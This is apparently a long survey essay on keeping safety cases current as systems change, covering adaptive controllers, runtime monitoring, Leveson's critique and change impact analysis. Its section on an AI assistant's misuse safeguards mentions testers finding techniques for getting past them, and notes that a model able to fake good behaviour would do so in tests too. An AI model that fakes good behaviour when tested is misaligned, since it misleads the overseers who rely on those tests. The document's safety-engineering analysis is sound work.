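Changing the structure of an argument is harder to automate, since someone has to judge whether the new reasoning makes sense. Usually, people write and review most of the argument beforehand and leave gaps for software to fill. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for doing this called ENTRUST.

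Before deployment, engineers use model checking to show that the controller cannot get stuck and always has a fallback. Model checking examines every state that a model of the software can reach. The engineers also prepare a safety argument with placeholders for the configuration in use and the evidence that that configuration meets the requirements.

During operation, the controller measures what has changed and puts the new values into a probabilistic model of the system. It calculates which of the available configurations would meet the requirements and switches to the one among them that uses the fewest resources. The results fill the placeholders in the safety argument. Software also stores each completed version of the argument for auditors, and an operator can be asked to endorse a major change before it happens.

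Calinescu and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of an underwater vehicle and a currency-trading service.

| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller can change | Speed, and which of three sensors are on | The provider of each of six services |
| Requirements | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | At least 90 percent of runs succeed, with a response time of at most 5 seconds |
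| Fallback if it finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds | Stop moving | Place no trades |
| Configurations to check | 147 | 64 |
| Time to check them all | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

In one scenario, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. Without a change, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller switched on sensor 1, switched off sensor 3 and raised the speed to 3.2 metres per second, which met both requirements.

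The controller made the right choice in all the simulated failures and recoveries, including trials with randomly chosen levels of energy use. When no configuration met the requirements, the vehicle stopped until a sensor recovered. There is weaker evidence that the completed arguments are good enough. Calinescu and colleagues did their own assessment of the arguments against published guidelines, and they acknowledge that they lack the industrial evidence they would need before approaching a regulator.

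Checking time grows exponentially with the number of options. With three providers for each trading service instead of two, there would be 729 configurations. At up to 30 milliseconds each, checking them could take about 22 seconds, so the system would exceed its two-second limit and switch to its fallback. The method as implemented suits systems with at most a few hundred configurations, although Calinescu and colleagues cite faster techniques that could extend it. The method also needs a safe fallback, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait as an underwater vehicle can.

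In ENTRUST's dynamic assurance case, only the configuration and its evidence change, while the claims and reasoning stay as people wrote them. This is similar to a predetermined change plan, except that software tests and releases each change in seconds. ENTRUST changes much less of the argument than regenerating it after a design change would.

Schneider et al. describe a related approach called ConSerts, in which engineers prepare variants of a formal safety argument and leave the final certification step until the system is running. Their case study is a coordinated convoy of vehicles. Such methods are still mostly prototypes. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on collaborative industrial robots, reports that practical applications remain scarce.

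### An AI assistant that never stops operating

An online AI assistant has no missions, so it has no natural break in which to revise its safety case. Its developer may also change it daily. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The assistant is trained to refuse harmful requests, other software blocks those that get through, and the developer bans suspicious users. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the assistant and the blocking software on newly discovered ways around these safeguards.

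The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a given kind of harm above a threshold. To estimate the risk, the developer pays a team of testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. A model combines those times with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. The result is how much more harm is expected per year with the assistant available than without it.

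Testing continues after release. The testers look for new techniques on the internet and may buy them on black markets, as a malicious user could. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The argument keeps the same structure, but the risk estimate changes, and with it the status of the claim that risk will stay below the threshold for the next month.

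Clymer and colleagues test the one-month limit by simulating the sudden appearance of a technique that defeats every safeguard. Risk does not cross the threshold for three months, because a novice needs a long time to turn the assistant's answers into harm. The three months begin when the technique appears, not when the developer learns of it, so the testers have two months to find it if the developer takes the full month to respond.

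An argument based on continued testing and a promised response suits a product that changes every day better than an argument that describes one fixed configuration. The numbers have much weaker support. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and the one-month limit is arbitrary. They also say the approach probably fails for harms that a user could cause within days or with only a few requests, since the developer could not respond in time.

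### What monitors can miss

A monitor can miss changes that its designers did not choose to measure. In the underwater vehicle, the controller's only live input is how often each sensor takes a measurement. A sensor that kept its normal rate but became less accurate would not trigger a new analysis. The controller could go on using a configuration that no longer met the requirement, and the argument for using it would still appear complete.

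Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, offer a systematic way to reduce such gaps. Engineers go through the safety argument before deployment and ask what could happen in operation to defeat each claim, assumption or piece of evidence. For every answer, they specify something to monitor and a trigger. Their example is a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians, and its triggers include:

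- a rate of missed pedestrians more than 10 percent above the rate in testing
- camera images outside the range of the test images
- more than six months since the last camera calibration
- a software version that nobody has approved

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count maintenance records and bug reports as monitoring too, so the method can detect changes that the car's sensors would miss. When a trigger is reached, people assess how badly the argument is affected. They may be able to rebut the challenge, for instance by showing that another sensor makes up for the missed detections. If they can't, they restrict where or how fast the car may drive, or take the fleet off the road, and revise the safety case to match.

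This addresses carelessness well but ignorance only partly. An engineer who had never thought of shadows would not have written a challenge about them for TaxiNet. Triggers based on overall performance help because they respond to a problem whatever its cause. But someone still has to find out how many pedestrians the car missed, and the car cannot report the ones it never detected.

Some assumptions are also hard to monitor. In the AI assistant example, one claim is that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. This claim rests partly on the judgement that language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The continual tests would be poor evidence about that assumption, because a model that could fake good behaviour would do so in those tests too.

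### How the model affects the number

A confidence figure depends on how its authors set up the calculation as well as on the facts. Suppose a claim rests on three sub-claims, each with a confidence of 0.9. Taking the lowest of the three figures gives the top claim a confidence of 0.9, while multiplying them, which assumes the sub-claims are independent, gives 0.73. Splitting one sub-claim into two more detailed ones could lower the product further, even though the system has not changed.

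Asaadi and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling the aircraft instead of the argument. They point out that earlier confidence measures relied on subjective data and were hard to validate objectively, whereas anyone with the simulator can compare the Bayesian network's estimates with the aircraft's true position.

But the claim also depends on how their model handles observations unlike the data used to build it. They say it spreads its probability evenly in such cases. If this means an equal probability for each of the nine strips, the two strips outside the limit receive 2/9 between them, or 22 percent. That is below the 30 percent threshold, so the claim would still hold when the model had no useful information about the aircraft's position. Spreading the probability evenly over each metre of a 45-metre runway would instead give a 91 percent chance of a violation. The software's separate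 estimate of the risk of leaving the runway might still slow the aircraft, but this shows why engineers should test what a live measure does when it has no useful information.

The risk is smaller if operators use the confidence values mainly to detect change. A sharp fall is a reason to investigate even if nobody can say exactly what a confidence of 0.72 means. The values are much harder to defend as the sole basis for continuing to operate, because then their absolute level matters.

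### Trading safety against performance

Asaadi and colleagues chose the 30 percent threshold with their industrial partners to limit the danger of leaving the runway without stopping the aircraft too often. This trade-off is unavoidable because an aircraft that stops at the slightest doubt is useless. Practical drift can easily begin here if an operator tired of false alarms raises the threshold to 35 percent and then 40.

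Software can do something similar without anyone deciding to relax a safeguard. ENTRUST's controller looks for the configuration that minimizes a cost function while meeting the requirements, and that configuration often meets them only narrowly. The underwater vehicle in the scenario responded to a failing sensor by going faster. The higher speed was within its limits but would be a poor choice if the model of the remaining sensors were slightly wrong.

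Defenders of live updates can reply that the controller optimises only within limits that people have already approved, so it cannot relax the requirement of 20 measurements to save energy. This is a real protection as long as the limits include a margin for errors in the model and the software cannot change them.

A stricter rule would let software reduce speed, restore a safeguard or stop the system immediately, but would let only people loosen a limit, and only at a review between missions. Under this rule, a false alarm causes delay but cannot loosen the approved limits. The delay could be considerable for the second taxiing network under an overcast sky, where the Bayesian model rejected one safe position in five. Reviewers would then be under pressure to raise the threshold, so they would need to know how many stops had been unnecessary and how many violations a higher threshold would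 have missed.

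## Relying less on structured arguments

Re-approving changes, revising the argument between missions and updating it live are all ways to keep a safety argument accurate. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks authorities should not base approval on such an argument at all. If she is right, updating the argument faster could create more paperwork without improving safety.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" to mean only an argument for why a system is safe. She doesn't object to developers reporting what they did to make it safe, which she says everyone does anyway.

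### Leveson's objections

Leveson's main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes or wants to show. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that there is always a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. An engineer who has to show that the taxiing network is accurate will tend to collect runs in which it does well. Having to find out when it fails would give the engineer more reason to test it on a sunny afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow causes errors. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

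Leveson also objects that the argument often comes too late. When engineers check safety only after settling the design, the best solution to a problem may mean redoing months of work. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, say this gives engineers a strong incentive to look for minor patches that they can argue are "safe enough". The argument then has little influence on the design.

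Her third complaint is about a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. She describes this in testimony on offshore drilling, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. She cites the Nimrod accident as an example, although Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have prevented it.

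Leveson would rather have regulators require specific safety work, such as a rigorous hazard analysis. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a railway safety case, objected that any system of regulation is open to confirmation bias, because developers supply the evidence and can be selective about it. Leveson replied that a required process avoids this bias, because the developer does not choose which information to provide. She also doubted that American regulators could find enough qualified people to judge each company's argument.

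The 737 MAX case supports Chambers's view. Boeing's safety assessment followed an established certification process, but the company relied on its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, despite contrary evidence from its own simulator. A required process limits which analyses a developer can skip, but the developer still chooses many of the assumptions.

### Checking assumptions in operation

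Leveson treats safety as a control problem. People, software and equipment have to keep a system within safe limits, and each person or program acts on a model of the system's current state. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong. On this view, an outdated document matters less than a pilot or manager whose beliefs about the system are out of date.

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, explains how an organisation could notice such errors. Engineers list the assumptions on which the system's safety depends, including those about managers and staff. They then choose leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption has failed or become weaker. Her terms for the other parts of the programme can be applied to the assumption that runway markings are rarely hidden:

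- **Shaping actions** keep an assumption true. The airport could repaint the markings every spring.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for it to fail. The airline could train pilots to take over when the markings disappear.
- **Signposts** are foreseeable changes with a planned response. Before flying to a snowier airport, the airline could survey the runway there.
- **Assumption checking** looks for changes that nobody planned. Staff could regularly compare how often the markings are hidden with what the engineers assumed.

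Her main example is the 1984 release of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Somebody had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, probably to save money, and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match. This removed the early warning. An airline would do the same if it relaxed a safeguard and then loosened the indicator to suit. An audit two years earlier had found many of the plant's defects, but the company did not make sure they were fixed.

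Monitoring therefore needs a management process that acts on the results. In her testimony, Leveson recommends that safety engineers advise managers on day-to-day operating decisions as well as on design. She was surprised to find no sign of a group doing this on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010.

She asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, and avoids estimating how likely that is. One reason is that such estimates have a poor record. For the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, the assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. Errors of this size are a serious problem for Denney and Pai's method, which needs numerical probabilities to decide whether a risk exceeds its target.

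Doing without probabilities has its own drawbacks. Almost any assumption could fail, so managers still have to decide which ones to check every week and which every year. Leveson accepts that plausibility could be seen as a stand-in for likelihood. An airline also can't use a yes-or-no judgement to decide whether to keep operating when the markings are hidden in one taxi operation in ten instead of one in twenty.

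### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Leveson says in her slides that there is "almost no evidence" that safety cases are effective. Some of the method's supporters largely agree. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work at the University of York, where GSN originated, write in *Safety Cases* (2021) that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. The main study they discuss, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. They call reports of successful large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes".

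The evidence that safety cases work is weak, but this does not show that they fail, and Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack strong evidence. However, safety cases cost money that organisations could spend on other safety work, so it matters whether they do more good than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

Offshore oil shows how hard this is to answer. In her 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson writes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this and that the published North Sea data do not support it. He agrees that confirmation bias is a danger, and says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge offshore safety cases so rigorously. Wilkinson is not neutral, because he helped develop the British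 system as a regulator, but he is right that such a claim needs a source.

Wilkinson also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. This suggests that safety cases can help find hazards, but a compulsory hazard analysis might have done the same.

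Leveson's best counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not use safety cases. She credits it with ending a period when the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average. Wilkinson replies that detailed rules suit one organisation with a few classes of similar submarine better than many companies with very different rigs. Leveson has also called it "dicey" to link countries' accident rates to their methods of regulation, because so much else differs, and the same caution applies to SUBSAFE.

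Habli and colleagues propose studying how safety cases affect what engineers do. They suggest, for example, that a clearer and more rigorous argument would reduce safety events caused by an autonomous taxiing system's software, but would make very little difference for conventional wheel-brake software. This is plausible, since engineers have much more experience with brakes. Researchers could compare a GSN safety case with a detailed hazard log and with standard aviation software documents, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues expect the study to be expensive and are unsure whether industry would pay for it.

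They also suggest that too much formality could be counterproductive, because mathematical notation can hinder communication and hide doubts that are hard to formalise. This is a reason to be cautious about live confidence figures, since recalculating confidence several times a second will not account for something the argument's author overlooked, such as the afternoon shadows.

### Building challenges into the argument

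One response to Leveson is to make authors look for reasons their own arguments might be wrong. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that confirmation bias, late arguments and paperwork exercises are real problems. He thinks the remedy is a better process, not another notation or tool.

In Hawkins's method, engineers write one level of the argument, then look for challenges to it. A challenge may be evidence that a claim is false or a reason its support is inadequate. The engineers decide how to answer each challenge and make any necessary changes to the argument or the system before writing the next level. Independent reviewers later repeat the search. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump.

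| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured. | Show that qualified engineers wrote the document and others checked it. |
| Somebody may modify the pump after it leaves the factory. | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in ways that nobody planned. | Train users, and audit how they use it. |
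| The list of hazards may be incomplete. | Show that the search for hazards was thorough, and have users report new ones. |
| Earlier pumps caused a hazard that is missing from the list: allergic reactions to their materials. | Add the hazard to the list and a claim about it to the argument. |

The challenge about unplanned use is especially relevant to a system that changes after approval. Part of the response is an audit that can only happen once hospitals have the pump, so later evidence could contradict a claim in the argument. If new evidence challenges the safety case, the operator may have to restrict or stop the system while engineers assess the damage to the case. Hawkins leaves the procedure for that assessment out of his method.

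An answer to a challenge can also go out of date. The challenge about modification no longer appears in the pump's main diagram once it has been answered with tests, but a later model with updatable software would make it relevant again. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of answered challenges, which would help an engineer notice when this happens.

The method deals well with late arguments, because a challenge can still change the design. It does less to counter confirmation bias, because the authors both raise the early challenges and judge the answers. Matthew Squair (2014), another participant in the mailing-list thread, would go further and make the safety case argue that the system is unsafe. He would treat the claim of safety as a scientific hypothesis and accept it only after it had been challenged with independent methods and evidence.

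Hawkins leaves to future work testing the method on more complex systems and with independent developers. He and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that a case study used only as an illustration can explain a method but has "no external validity". By that standard, the insulin pump example does not show that his method makes systems safer.

### Arguing for the whole life of a system

Another reply is that the critics are describing safety cases that people have misunderstood or done badly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say a safety case should develop with the system from the start of its design until its retirement. *Safety Case Development*, an early paper, had already defined the purpose of a safety case as arguing that a system will be acceptably safe "throughout its life (and decommissioning)". But an argument written before the system enters service could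 cover its whole life, and so satisfy that definition, without ever being revised. Kelly and McDermid went further and wanted a "living argument" that always describes the system's safety correctly.

Feakins and colleagues direct most of their criticism at safety cases for the most capable AI models. They say these cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. A fuller case for an AI model would also cover how the developer chose its training data and methods.

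The criticism is fair for the period before release but weaker for the period after it. Buhl and colleagues require a new safety case once a model has changed too much, and Clymer and colleagues describe an AI assistant that is tested for as long as it is available. The missing part still matters for later changes. For example, if a safety case records that developers left certain biology papers out of the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, the next team to retrain the model will know not to put them back.

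Feakins and colleagues also respond to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning. He says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to bring together evidence about risks throughout development. This describes the method's purpose well, but it does not answer Leveson's complaint, which is about what organisations do in practice.

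### What a written argument might add

The two sides partly agree. Leveson and Thomas want engineers to record their assumptions and the reasons for their design decisions, and to trace hazards to the affected code. Hawkins wants operators to monitor for evidence against the safety case. Either approach could lead an airline to write down its assumption about runway markings and check it. They still disagree about whether organising such assumptions into a safety argument reveals problems that monitoring and good change control would miss.

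An argument might help with a change like the sharper steering controller. Change control would require new tests of the controller, and monitoring might show that the aircraft now stays closer to the centreline. Neither would necessarily reveal that the safeguards have less time to act after a wrong position estimate. An argument that stated how much time they need would prompt a reviewer to ask whether they still have it. The small taxiing argument does not state this, so the benefit of an argument depends on how thorough its author was.

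A good hazard analysis might lead engineers to the same question. Leveson's technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers unsafe interactions between components as well as component failures. She reports in her slides that STPA identified so many ways for a new US missile defence system to launch by accident that the project was delayed by six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. This is good evidence that STPA finds problems, although it comes from the technique's inventor, and she compares STPA with older hazard analysis methods rather than with a safety case.

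A fairly cheap experiment could test the disagreement. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same system and the same list of proposed changes, some of them unsafe in ways that are hard to spot. One group would get a structured argument, and the other would get a hazard analysis and a list of assumptions that took equal effort to prepare. Counting the unsafe changes each group caught would take far less than five years, though it would not show which method prevents more accidents. Whatever the result, monitoring and change control should come first in a limited budget, because nobody can keep an argument up to date without them.

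## Can the effects of a change on the argument be traced?

An engineer can learn of a change through monitoring and change control. The engineer then has to find out which claims and evidence the change affects, a task called change impact analysis.

Every approach that keeps a structured argument depends on tracing how a change affects it. Under fixed approval, a manufacturer has to decide whether an update affects anything the authority approved. An airline that revises its argument between missions has to identify which claims need rewriting when an indicator is breached. If software updates the argument during operation, someone has to work out beforehand which claim each alarm bears on. If people miss affected claims, the revised argument is still stale, and its recent date makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

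### Five steps from change to repair

Kelly and McDermid set out a procedure in 1999 for arguments written in GSN. The first three steps assess the damage and the last two repair it:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the argument, such as a new regulation, a design change or operating data that contradict a prediction.
2. Find the elements that the challenge touches directly, and put a cross through them on the diagram.
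3. Follow the arrows to find what else the challenge could affect.
4. Decide how to respond. The engineer may be able to weaken a claim, narrow the context or produce new evidence.
5. Repair the argument from the top down, starting with the highest damaged claim and ending with the evidence.

A repair can damage another part of the argument, so the engineer has to put it through the same steps.

The first step, noticing a change that affects the argument, can be the hardest. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The safety argument assumes that they respond to it, but no part of the train has changed, so nobody has a modification to report.

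The third step follows fixed rules. A challenge to a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it. A challenge to a context or assumption also spreads downwards to everything that inherits it.

Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the procedure on the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Two kinds of evidence support the claim that the computer responds within the required 5 seconds. Code analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. This undermines the claim about the analysis, but the tests still support the claim that the computer responds in time, with 2.6 seconds to spare.

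The engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid prefer the last option. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would correct the claim about the analysis and link it to the new report, and the 5-second claim would not change. The example shows how independent evidence and a generous margin can stop damage from spreading through the argument. It is an easy case because the engineers know exactly which report the flawed tool produced.

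### Retraining the taxiing network

Suppose developers retrain the taxiing aircraft's network on more images of runway intersections. The engineer crosses out the taxi runs that support the claim about the network's accuracy (G2). Because the training images have changed, the engineer also crosses out assumption A1, that images in service resemble those used in training and testing.

If A1 is attached to the top claim, every claim below inherits it, so the rules flag the whole argument even though the retraining affects only part of it.

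| Element | Why the rules flag it | Whether retraining affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim (G1) | It relies on G2. | Yes. It lacks support until G2 has new evidence. |
| Network accuracy (G2) | Its taxi runs tested the old network. | Yes. |
| Controller (G3) | It inherits A1. | No. Its simulated runs used the true position, not the network's estimates. |
| Safeguards (G4) | It inherits A1. | Probably. The failover has to recognise the new network's errors, which may look different. |
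| Hidden markings (A2) | It is attached to the top claim, which is now in doubt. | No. The state of the paint does not depend on the network. |

Kelly and McDermid call the flagged elements the potential effect of the change, as distinct from its actual effect. Their rules are deliberately pessimistic, and the engineer decides which flags matter. They suggest recording the reason for each decision that an element is unaffected. This is good advice, because if the engineer wrongly decides that the safeguards are unaffected, a later reviewer would otherwise have no reasoning to check.

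The safeguards also show a weakness in the method. The rules flag them only because of where the author happened to attach A1. The author could just as reasonably have attached it to G2, since it concerns the network. An engineer tracing the damage from G2 up to the top claim would then have had no particular reason to look at G4. The real connection is that the failover's 32 flight tests used the old network, which the diagram does not record.

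Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that GSN shows how evidence supports claims, but not how one piece of evidence depends on another. They say engineers must work out those dependencies separately before using the diagram.

### Too many flags and too little guidance

Researchers have since tried to automate parts of this procedure. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020, which described 26 approaches. They found that:

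- 15 of the approaches identify only the elements that a change touches directly and do not follow the effects through the argument
- 17 can flag elements that the change does not affect, according to the review's comparison table
- 2 estimate the size of the effect
- 9 give no guidance on how to update the safety case

Most existing guidance covers only a few kinds of change. For example, several approaches recommend repeating a test or proof after a design change but do not explain what to do if the new result is bad.

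Most approaches that avoid false alarms handle only very specific changes or kinds of system. Cârlan and Gallina helped to develop one of the exceptions, so an independent comparison would be useful.

False alarms waste time, but they are less dangerous than missed effects. The review assesses how many unaffected elements each approach flags but has no criterion for how many affected elements it misses. An approach could therefore look accurate in the review because it flags very little.

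None of the 26 approaches reviewed handles a change in a contextual assumption, which is the review's most important finding for systems that drift. When an assumption changes, an engineer has to check by hand everything that depends on it. If snow or worn paint made the markings harder to see, these tools would give an airline only a list of everything below A2.

### How engineers did it in practice

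de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, asked people who supply, check or request safety evidence how they trace changes. They received 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 industries, with aerospace the most common. The table shows how respondents worked out the consequences when different items changed.

| What changed | Entirely by hand | With a tool that at least suggested affected items |
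|---|---|---|
| Source code | 31.5% | 52% |
| Requirements | 40% | 26% |
| Safety case | 56.1% | 16% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68.1% | 11% |

The rest had more limited help, such as a search function. Working by hand meant reading documents and asking colleagues. Engineers therefore had the least help with assumptions, which the approaches in the 2021 review also handle worst.

Half of the 90 people who answered a question about difficulties said poor tool support was a problem in most or all of their projects. A third said the same about determining how a change affected safety. Experienced respondents reported difficulties almost as often as newcomers, which suggests that practice alone does not solve them.

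Of 73 respondents, 21 said that changes elsewhere had affected the safety case in few or none of their projects. De la Vara and colleagues suggest that engineers may have made most changes before writing the safety case, that the changes may not have mattered to it, or that nobody may have updated it properly. The survey data don't show which explanation is right, but the third would mean that safety cases were out of date, which would fit what happened with the 737 MAX.

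The researchers collected the responses between November 2013 and January 2014, mainly through LinkedIn groups and mailing lists. The figures show that the problem was widespread then, but tools may have improved in the almost thirteen years since.

### Safety contracts

Engineers can reduce the work by deciding in advance how much a component can change before anyone needs to revisit the argument. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, 2015) calculates these limits from a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause an accident or a loss of function.

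Their example is the unit that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. The probability that a fault in the unit causes a loss of braking commands must be below 3.3 in 100,000 flights, and the estimate is 0.15 in 100,000. For each component failure, they calculate how far its probability could rise, with everything else unchanged, before the unit missed its target.

A monitor that wrongly reports a fault can cause the loss by itself, so this failure could become only about 40 times as likely. An electronics failure in one of the unit's two channels could become nearly 1,000 times as likely, because the other channel would normally take over.

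Each limit goes into a safety contract. The contract guarantees that the unit will meet its target on four assumptions:

- only this component's failure probability rises
- it rises by no more than the limit
- the failure remains independent of the others
- the logic of the fault tree stays the same

If a change stays within the contract, the engineer records the new failure probability and leaves the argument unchanged. If it breaks the contract, the engineer follows a label on the diagram to the claims that need attention.

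The limits themselves need checking. The published contract for the monitor allows its failure probability to increase by 3.23 in 100,000, but that figure is the highest value the probability is permitted to reach. Taken literally, the contract would allow the probability of losing braking commands to reach about 3.38 in 100,000, just above the target.

The assumption that only one component changes is a more serious restriction. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is allowed at most 2 excursions per 100,000 operations, and its current risk is 1.6. Under the formula in Denney and Pai's example, the proportion of operations with hidden markings could rise from 5 to 6.3 percent, or the failover's failure rate could rise from 25 to about 32 percent. If both rose that far, the risk would be about 2.5 per 100,000, even though each change alone would be acceptable.

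Jaradat and Bate's *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* describes an extended version that divides the allowance among several components. In the taxiing example, an equal division would limit hidden markings to about 5.6 percent of operations and failover failures to about 28 percent of uses. These limits are stricter, but both could be reached at once without exceeding the target.

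Jaradat and Bate say the method is less useful for software changes because engineers struggle to estimate how likely software is to fail. A software update can also break the assumption that channels fail independently. If both brake channels receive the same faulty update, they may fail together, even though each channel's estimated failure rate is no worse than before.

The 2015 paper covers only the first four of the method's seven steps, ending with attaching the contracts to the argument. It does not analyse a real change, find the affected claims or update them, and leaves that for later work. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) extends the idea by comparing the limits in the contracts with data from operation. This comparison could reveal that a component has deteriorated, even though nobody decided to change it.

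### Linking the engineering documents

Another approach is to link the requirements, designs, code and tests behind a safety case, then compare the linked sets for the old and new versions of the system. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) presents SAFA, a tool that does this. SAFA identifies the parts of the safety case that a change affects and recommends updates to the case, the documents behind it and the links between them.

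If a developer rewrote the code that meets a safety requirement but left the test unchanged, a comparison would show new code linked to an old test. This is more direct than following arrows on a GSN diagram because the engineer can see both what changed and which claim it supports.

Cârlan and colleagues say that SAFA detects additions, deletions and modifications and gives guidance on updates. They also found that it can flag unaffected elements and does not automatically trace effects through the rest of the argument.

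The University of Notre Dame's commercialisation office says that SAFA halves the time it takes to revise a safety case, from 2–6 months to 1–3 months. The figure is from a list of market advantages in Notre Dame IDEA Center's *Guided Safety Analysis for Cyber Physical Systems*, which also rates the tool as an experimental proof of concept. Even if the saving is real, a faster revision is an improvement only if engineers still find the effects that matter. A better test would compare how many affected elements they miss with and without the tool.

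### Regenerating the argument

Engineers can avoid some tracing by having software regenerate part of the argument after each change. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) try this on a hypothetical robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one.

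The engineers write a mathematical model of the robot and a list of properties to check, such as the probability that it enters a forbidden zone. When somebody saves the list, a plug-in runs PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities from the model. The plug-in then writes a GSN argument with one claim for each property and the new result as its evidence, so nobody has to remember to replace the old result.

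The wider framework has three phases, for design, operation and later changes to the system, but Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first. They plan for the third phase to sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change, then use cost estimates to decide which evidence to replace first. This would bring the framework closer to Kelly and McDermid's full procedure.

Even the design phase is only partly automatic. Engineers have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand. They also label the finished argument by hand, for example with the cost of replacing each piece of evidence, and would have to make sure that the next regeneration did not erase the labels. The plug-in responds only to changes in the list of properties, so an engineer who edited just the model of the robot could be left with an argument based on the old model.

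Regeneration also repeats any mistake engineers made in translating a claim into mathematics. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot slow down. The formula requires only that the robot be in its cautious mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that failed to enter that mode at the first warning but entered it at the second could satisfy the formula. The software would keep the evidence up to date, but the evidence would not establish the claim.

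### What each method would do for the taxiing aircraft

The three methods would handle the retrained taxiing network differently. With a safety contract, engineers would have to check whether the network's failure probability was still within its limit, which they would not know until they had tested it. Regeneration would need a formal model of the network and its surroundings. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave learned components for future work, and it is hard to see how an engineer would write a formula for "images that resemble the training images".

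Linked documents would help most, provided the links include versions. Jaradat and colleagues recommend labelling each piece of evidence with the inputs that produced it and their version numbers. The label on the failover's 32 flight tests would then list the old network, supplying the connection that the GSN diagram lacked. A simple search would find the tests as soon as the network changed.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends that evidence for a frequently updated AI system carry timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions. It counts retraining, new tools and changes to the software around a model as updates. This is sensible because a model can do more harm once it has access to a new tool, even if its parameters have not changed.

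### Language models

Language models could help find dependencies that the formal links leave out. A model can search test reports, design notes and emails, detect that the failover tests used the old network, and flag those tests for an engineer to check.

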